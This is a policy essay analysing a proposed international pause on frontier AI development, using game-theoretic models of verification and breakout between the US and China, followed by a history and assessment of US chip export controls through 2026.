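In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its own software. According to Scientific American, the company concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It did not offer to stop alone. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) quotes its condition that several leading developers in several countries agree to stop "under the same conditions", and that each be able to verify that the others have stopped.

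This condition makes sense if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would stop if it expected the other to. It also means that a company can support a pause in principle and keep building until others join. In November, Amodei went further and said a pause was both infeasible and undesirable. Better verification would address only the objection about feasibility. He thinks AI has great benefits, that careful developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

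### The two tests in Gan's model

A pause of five years, let alone decades, would have to survive many changes in what each country could gain by cheating. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. They agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while they continue safety research. At each review, either can comply or start a secret programme. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

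| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These figures come from assumptions about what each country values. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control over AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them gets away with a breakout. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither country advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

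- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- An undetected breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- An open race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, a pause is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring can change this because a country that catches its rival cheating in time will restart its own programme, which gives it 1.0 rather than the 0.6 it would get by waiting. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

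Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the response window in months. Gan measures the window from the start of the secret programme, so the discovery has to come within it. The chance that a cheater escapes discovery for that long is e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if:

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

The chance of escape can therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

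That would give them only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, but that is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater gains 0.7 over compliance if it escapes but loses 1.5 if its rival catches it.

The monitoring must also be worthwhile for both countries. Gan assumes that it reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Since a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The response window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than the pause adds.

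### Why time runs out during a pause

At the start, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan assumes that 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from copying the leader. As the gap closes, there is less left to copy, so copying slows and the follower has to do more of the work itself.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a secret programme that starts in month 24 begins with 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. Because research has diminishing returns, its own work goes only about four times as fast. It can still catch up in less time, although the leader's visible advantage has not changed.

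| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would leave each with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it could get from racing. Plan A's pause would have more than three years left when the agreement in this example stopped being worth keeping.

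### What would make an agreement last longer

If monitoring costs half as much as Gan assumes, the minimum window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. After that, a breakout would fail because the follower couldn't catch up before the 36-month pause ended and the leader restarted on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much as Gan assumes, the minimum window is 13.79 months and the agreement can't begin. This is a strong argument for developing cheap inspection methods before negotiations start.

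Shared safety research also helps the agreement last. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause falls by 32 per cent if the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader. Applying that reduction to the game lowers the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

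Slow decisions shorten the time the agreement can hold. If the leader needs one month to restart after it discovers a breakout, the agreement lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. With three months of argument over the evidence, the agreement would last until around month seven.

The agreement is also harder to sustain when the follower has as much compute as the leader. A follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months, so at Gan's baseline cost the agreement could never start. Rivals have usually accepted limits when they were roughly level, but an AI pause might be easiest to enforce when the follower is well behind and has the most reason to suspect that the pause is meant to keep it there.

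In Gan's model, catch-up time falls during a pause only because compute grows, so countries could stop the decline by freezing the number of chips each has. A cheater would then have to break out with roughly the compute it had when the deal began. Plan A's provision for destroying new capacity has a similar purpose, and the model supports this provision better than it supports most of the plan's other details.

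A rival that controlled a kill switch could use it for blackmail, and a country planning to cheat would try to disable the switch. Better algorithms would also shorten the time a secret programme needed, even with a fixed number of chips.

### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 follows from the chosen numbers, and Gan does not offer it as a forecast. No evidence supports the values for survival and control, and small changes to the payoffs can change the result substantially. If an undetected breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, the minimum window would be 12.5 months and the agreement would fail on the first day.

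How long the agreement holds also depends on the assumed chance of catastrophe in a race, which is 40 per cent in the game but 80 per cent in the simulation that supplies the catch-up times. At 80 per cent, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. At 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

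Gan calculates the follower's window but assumes that the leader's is fixed at 12 months. The leader's chips also multiply during the pause, so it too could break out faster as time passes. If 12 months of full-speed progress at the start would give the leader a decisive lead, its temptation to cheat ends the agreement at month 12.4. Chinese negotiators would therefore have at least as much reason to worry about an American breakout as American negotiators would have to worry about Chinese cheating.

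The model also includes the expense of monitoring but not the harm from exposing secrets to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman found that this harm to security is the main reason arms control is rare. If the loss of secrets reduced each country's payoff by a further 0.5, the agreement would be worth only 1.0 more than a race before subtracting the expense of monitoring. The minimum window would rise to 10.3 months, and the agreement would end just before month six.

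A larger problem for anyone who fears a decisive breakout is that, in the model, deterrence can hold even when an attempted breakout would have a 68 per cent chance of success. A government might want that chance below 10 per cent, in case its rival misjudged the odds or wanted victory more than expected. With a 12-month window, this would take 0.192 findings a month, more than three times the most that either country would pay for. Even at the highest rate they would pay for, a breakout on the first day would have a 51 per cent chance of not being discovered in time.

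Overtaking a paused leader may also not be decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of AI first, at month 39.6. The cheater gains a lasting advantage only if it can use its temporary lead, perhaps to sabotage the rival's data centres. If the lead had no such use, the model would be too pessimistic about an agreement.

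Other simplifications in the model could push the date either way. It assumes that monitors never raise false alarms and that their findings are public and undisputed, and monitoring in most arms control falls well short of this. But it also assumes a single round, and countries that expected to renew an agreement many times might be more willing to comply.

The model is most useful for showing how the terms depend on each other. A negotiator who wants a longer pause needs cheaper monitoring, a faster response, fewer new chips or a more valuable agreement. A lead that looks large on the first day doesn't guarantee any of these.

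### What the extra time would buy

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for research on current models.

Gan's simulation starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that there is a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed. It then adds a racing follower with weaker safety research.

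| What the countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and uses all its compute to serve customers | 71% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and do safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% |

The simulation's large gains from safety research depend partly on the assumption that a year of research at the normal rate cuts later danger by almost two-thirds. Nobody knows whether real research would be that productive. MIRI's researchers think the problem is much harder, which is why they would accept a halt lasting decades.

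The table also assumes that the first country to reach the highest level of AI makes the other's systems harmless, for example by building defences against them. If the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader reaches that level, a two-year joint pause leaves a 79 per cent chance of catastrophe. A pause may only postpone catastrophe if one country is careful and the other is still careless when it ends.

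Badly designed limits in one country could raise the global risk. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk exceeds a ceiling. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent when the leader has no rival, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent when a follower is racing. The risk rises because the rule slows the leader mostly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up and two very capable systems are dangerous at once.

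Spreading the delay over the whole period lowers the risk more. If the leader spends 5 per cent of its compute on improving its models and 25 per cent on safety from the beginning, the global risk falls to 41 per cent. Legislators who want speed limits on self-improving AI would need to consider when the limits take effect as well as how strict they are.

### Objections to a pause

Critics doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement to slow or pause frontier AI. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE that private data centres and research into algorithms are far harder to track than nuclear facilities. Goldstein thinks China is unlikely to join and notes that Anthropic never mentions China in its discussion of the problem. He also quotes the company's admission that earlier inspection systems took decades to build.

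Kokotajlo replies that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. He estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with declared ones.

This answer is good for the years before Plan A's pause, when the open projects would still be advancing, but weaker once they stop. In Gan's model, the follower does only as much of its own research as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, but it catches a paused leader in a year because it can also copy. Plan A would make research transparent, which would help inspectors but could also help a secret project copy it. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the missing 1 per cent could matter.

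Some doubts about a pause concern the motives of those proposing it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public days before it raised the idea. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning set the pace. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, as a missile freeze would have protected America's in 1962. That is a reason for governments and independent experts to write the rules, but it does not show that the risks are small.

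The White House has so far left much of the work to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight as voluntary. Such promises may improve safety, but they give China no assurance about how fast American companies will advance.

A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and IFP warns that slowing AI could slow growth and delay medical breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, along with the loss of America's lead and the risk that inspections would leak secrets.

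Whether a pause is worth the delay depends partly on how much it reduces the danger. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a five-year pause would mean five million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If AI would prevent 50 million deaths a year, most of the world's total, the pause would have to lower that chance by about 3 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that a pause would barely reduce the risk, could reasonably reject it.

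The cost would be lower if people kept finding new uses for existing models, which both MIRI's draft and IFP's version of pacing would allow. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy the growth only if they avoid the risks. IFP adds that without a careful plan, governments may adopt a hasty one. If a serious accident happened before they had prepared, voters might demand a crude measure such as a ban on all new data centres, which would block useful work along with dangerous research.

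The power to enforce a pause is also a danger. Under MIRI's draft, two governments would initially decide which AI research the rest of the world could do, and one of them, China's, is already authoritarian. A ban on keeping more than 16 advanced chips outside monitored sites would affect universities and fairly small companies. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

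Critics of Plan A have called its chip tracking a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The plan's defenders answer that the tracking is meant to let the United States and China know where the chips are, so that neither has to trust the other. Kokotajlo would also avoid a single global regulator by having each country regulate its own companies while the others check the results.

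These safeguards would limit what any one government could do to another, but would do less to protect citizens from their own. A state that licensed every large training run could favour its political allies or reserve the best models for itself. A race carries a similar danger, because a company that automated its research could keep far stronger models for its own use than it released to the public. Amodei argues that neither governments nor companies should have full control of very powerful AI. A pause would need courts, legislatures or other independent bodies that could overrule the people enforcing it, but the main proposals cover this in much less detail than how to catch foreign cheaters.

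## Export controls and other ways of denying a rival the means

An export control is a legal restriction on selling or transferring a technology abroad. Unlike an agreement to slow down, it does not need the rival's consent. Since 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI by refusing to sell it the best chips and the machines that make them.

Denial limits only the rival. The state that imposes it can keep building as fast as it likes, and does not need inspectors or promises. But the rival has agreed to nothing, so it is free to smuggle, rent or copy what it has been denied, or to build a substitute. Denial also achieves little if a third country sells the rival the same thing.

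### The embargo on the Soviet bloc

The main precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It was not based on a treaty and relied on its members to enforce lists they had agreed unanimously. For several years, members embargoed more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade.

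Scholars disagree about how much CoCom delayed Soviet technology, because nobody can observe how the Soviet Union would have developed without it. In *Western Economic Warfare* (1968), the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson concluded that the early embargo had done little to slow Soviet growth or weaken the Soviet military. The case for a delay is stronger in computing. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, which American customers had used since 1965. The first Soviet copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor. But central planning and poor manufacturing also held Soviet computing back, so the whole lag can't be attributed to the embargo.

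Some companies also evaded CoCom's controls. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold a Soviet shipyard computer-controlled equipment for making submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the Soviet navy had begun making them quieter before the sale. The US National Academy of Sciences, in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), found that Soviet efforts to acquire Western technology were large and often successful. It estimated that export controls cost the American economy about $9 billion in 1985, and favoured shorter control lists that all the allies would enforce.

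AI chips are a better target than most of what CoCom listed, because so few companies can make them. But China is a much stronger manufacturer than the Soviet Union was, and it is far more closely tied to the countries trying to deny it chips.

### Chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

The Biden administration announced the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes how the controls stopped American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. They also restricted chipmaking equipment. The chip ban covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the result to China as the A800.

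CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults the 2022 rule for relying on connection speed, and its drafters for underestimating what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Chinese factories also did better than American officials had expected. The controls were supposed to hold them at 14 to 16 nanometres, but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a more advanced 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

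The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, revised the rule in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. According to Access Partnership's *Access Alert*, the revision dropped connection speed as a test, which brought the A800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was slow enough at calculation to be legal but had fast memory, so it was more useful for running models than for training them. Nvidia designed its chips to reach each legal limit, as the navies had built every cruiser to the treaty maximum.

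In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to regulate the worldwide supply of advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, also added a control on the weights of some advanced models. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, with China in the lowest, and would have restricted Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

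US policy on selling individual chips to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it lifted the restriction. On 8 December it said it would allow sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms. Officials judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order, submit a sample of each shipment to an independent American laboratory, and list any remote users based in China or certain other countries. Total shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers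 in the United States. The cap resembles the ratios in the Washington naval treaty, but the United States set it alone and it covers only one class of chip.

### The limit on rented computing power

A Chinese company could avoid most of these rules by renting the chips instead of buying them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that American officials decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that cloud computing was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Beijing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that such data centres had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies.

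In August 2026 an American agency began to map these rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to the release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a new rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

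A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works with. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on 4-bit values, so its TPP is 54,000. The older H100 performs about 2,000 trillion on 8-bit values, so its TPP is 16,000. The limit is therefore about 220 B300s or 750 H100s. At around $40,000 each, 220 B300s cost about $9 million.

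That is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second each, 750 H100s would complete 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, about a fortieth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Training a model like DeepSeek's R1 on them would take about five months.

A developer might try to avoid the rule by renting 200 chips in each of 50 places. The rule counts data centres as one if they share work over a network, so it should catch a training run split between sites. It may be less effective against a company that rents small, separate groups of chips to serve customers or run experiments, since neither requires the groups to work together.

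Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. American companies operating in the five countries are exempt from the licence requirement for those countries if the chips' exporters report regularly.

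*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out a large gap in US export controls: a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes a bill meant to bring some remote use of chips in the United States under export control law. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access.

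Controls on chips also do little to stop a rival from copying a finished model. The November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so protecting the weights depends mainly on the companies' own security. A rival can also copy a model through distillation, which doesn't require access to the weights.

### China's refusals and its own controls

China has sometimes resisted buying chips that the United States was willing to sell. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. In September its internet regulator told leading technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. By the time Trump approved the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese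 chips, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent of China's market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

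China is also preparing to deny technology to others. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover running a restricted model on computers overseas, but not using one through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

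The draft would barely slow American developers, who do not depend on Chinese models. But it suggests that Beijing now thinks it has AI worth protecting, and it gives Chinese negotiators controls of their own to bargain with.

### How much computing power reaches China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, but it is far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, its output would be 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

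Memory is the immediate bottleneck for China's AI chip production. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed next to the processor, and Chinese companies can't yet make much of it. Huawei is using ordinary memory in half its 2026 chips, and another third depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. By then the larger problem will be the processors themselves, because SMIC can't buy the lithography machines needed to make them as dense as Taiwan's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026).

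Smuggling replaces some of the computing power that export controls deny China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power for AI. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

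The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI added up cases from indictments and news reports, then scaled up the result, guessing that these cases made up about a quarter of the total. It also made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The two estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but the first depends heavily on two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven.

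Nanos and colleagues, who work for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, give a higher figure. According to their data, restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, and newer chips would do more computing with it. Much of their data is private. The public trade records they cite are hard to interpret, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it shipped the server, and many servers contain no restricted chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a narrower and more telling comparison: China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China.

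Chinese companies also use rented chips, and no public estimate covers all of them. Nvidia found 86,000 processors at the sites of Megaspeed, which rents computing power to Chinese companies. That is more than a hundred times the new limit. The rule seems to have affected such businesses immediately. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

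| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output in 2026 (H100-equivalents)** | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
| **Share of AI computing power delivered since 2022** | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| **Performance of best chip in 2026 (trillion 4-bit operations a second)** | 13,500 (B300) | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 7 to 1 |
| **Capacity of Colossus 2 and of Huawei's Horinger site** | 100 | 7 | 14 to 1 |

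The first row shows a larger difference than there is in what developers can use, since Nvidia sells to many countries and some of its chips reach China. The second row is a better guide, though it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Slower chips and slower models

The gap between models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found a larger gap in computer security. Both compare models that anyone can download with the best closed ones. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may too.

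A developer can be four years behind in chips but only a few months behind in models. Suppose a Chinese developer has one-seventh of an American rival's computing power, and better algorithms triple what every developer can do with the same chips each year. The Chinese developer would need about 21 months to match what its rival can do today if its stock of chips stayed the same, or about 12 months if the stock also grew 2.5-fold a year. The measured gap is shorter still, probably because followers can copy methods, distil models and concentrate their chips on fewer projects.

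The controls may have worked even if the gap is small. Their effect is the difference between the models China has built and the models it would have built without them, and nobody can observe the latter. Estimating that difference requires knowing how many more chips Chinese developers would have bought, how much those chips would have improved their models, and whether Huawei would have become a serious chipmaker if Nvidia had kept its market in China.

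Prices give a rough measure of the first of these. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s before the April 2025 ban and got 220,000 H100-equivalents. At about $31,000 each, the same money would have bought 580,000 H100s, or 2.6 times as much computing power. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. The controls therefore raised the price of computing power for Chinese buyers by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.6. On the assumptions in the earlier example, an increase of that size would delay Chinese models by between two and ten months.

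This calculation is crude, because Nvidia could not have met so much extra demand in 2024 and companies that rented chips abroad paid no such premium. But the result is about as large as the measured gap, so the controls could account for most of the American lead or only a small part of it.

Money could explain much of the lead instead. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls. Software matters too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

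The chip shortage could matter more later than it does now. A follower can copy an idea in months, but it needs chips to use it. If AI systems take over most research, how fast a country advances will depend partly on how many of them it can run. With one-seventh of the chips, China could run about one-seventh as many automated researchers of the same kind. The November rule may also constrain China more than earlier controls did, because it restricts the cheapest legal route. Its effect on Chinese models won't be visible until the next ones are released.

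### A lead that could be spent on caution

Supporters of denial often argue that it makes the race safer. If the United States is far enough ahead, its developers can pause to test a dangerous model, or to work out how to control it, without losing the race. Anthropic's call in May 2026 for a lead of 12 to 24 months fits this argument, though a company that sells AI also gains commercially from weaker competitors.

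Several models of racing support part of the case for export controls, because in these models rivals compete less when one is far ahead than when they are nearly equal. In Gan's simulation, catastrophe was also much less likely when the leader paused for safety research, even though the follower kept going. A joint pause would be easier to enforce if China had fewer chips, because China would need longer to catch up after breaking out of it.

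But the lead has value only if somebody uses it to slow down, and a lead over China does not protect a company that slows down from its American rivals. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and one month ahead of Anthropic. It can pause for one month before it loses first place. American companies would all have to slow down together to use the other five months. That is the second step in Amodei's plan, and it may require the government's help. The present government has shown little interest in slowing anyone down, and it justifies the controls as a way to stay ahead.

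The leader also has to know how long its lead is. If American intelligence estimates the lead at three to nine months, a cautious government would plan to use no more than three. Export controls encourage Chinese secrecy, which makes the estimate less certain and the usable part of the lead shorter.

Denial can also make the rivals more hostile. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leader can take a level of precaution equal to its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's precautions are 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If export controls lengthened the lead to 0.5 but raised enmity to 0.8, precautions would fall to about 0.63 and the risk would rise to about 37 per cent. In this model, a longer lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger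 proportion than enmity.

It is hard to judge how much hostility the controls have added. Morrison Foerster says they are meant to limit China's ability to develop and deploy frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes", and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the target is China's economy as well as its military. On 17 November China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures over the remote-access rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But relations were already poor in 2022, and loosening the controls in 2025 produced little visible goodwill.

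A more serious danger arises if denial works very well. If China expected to fall permanently behind, it would have the usual motive of a declining state to take risks before its position got worse. The weaker side may find a long lead intolerable, though supporters of controls tend to describe it as safe. The case for protecting a lead is therefore most convincing when the lead is moderate and the government holding it has already said what it will do with the time.

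### Self-reliance and the loss of a shared supply

Critics have long warned that refusing to sell chips to China would push it to make its own. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument, as it does, but the change in its market share supports part of the argument. A Chinese company that can't rely on getting American chips has a reason to put up with Huawei's worse software, and its orders pay for Huawei's next chip.

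China needs more than a desire for self-reliance, however. It was subsidising its chip industry well before 2022, and Huawei in 2026 is short of memory and good factories, not customers. Withholding chips gives Huawei more customers, but withholding chipmaking equipment limits how many of them it can serve. As long as the equipment controls hold, the chip controls harm the United States less than critics fear. CoCom's history suggests watching the allies, since Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment. One bill in the Senate would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions.

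After 2030, the United States could lose its influence over China's chip supply if China learns to make advanced lithography machines. The world would then have two separate chip industries. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies. This may discourage China from fighting over Taiwan, but less so if it becomes self-reliant.

A divided supply would also make it harder to verify an agreement by tracing chips from the factory, as smuggling already does. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's central estimate are enough for more than twenty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and American officials do not know where most of them are. The Chinese government might be able to find out, since selling these chips is legal inside China, but it would also have to be willing to share what it learned.

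Legal sales leave better records than smuggling. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to name their Chinese remote users, and the owner of a rented data centre in Malaysia can identify its customers, meter their use and cut them off. If the November rule sends those customers to smugglers or to Huawei, China will have less computing power, but the United States will know less about it. That trade-off is good for a government that wants to slow China down and has no hope of an agreement, but worse for one that hopes to negotiate limits, because the same chips would be easier to monitor in Malaysia than in an unknown building in China.

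### Trading controls for limits

The two governments have already bargained over export controls. In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In November it suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which China put off new controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic components. Diplomacy may also have slowed enforcement. ABC News reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

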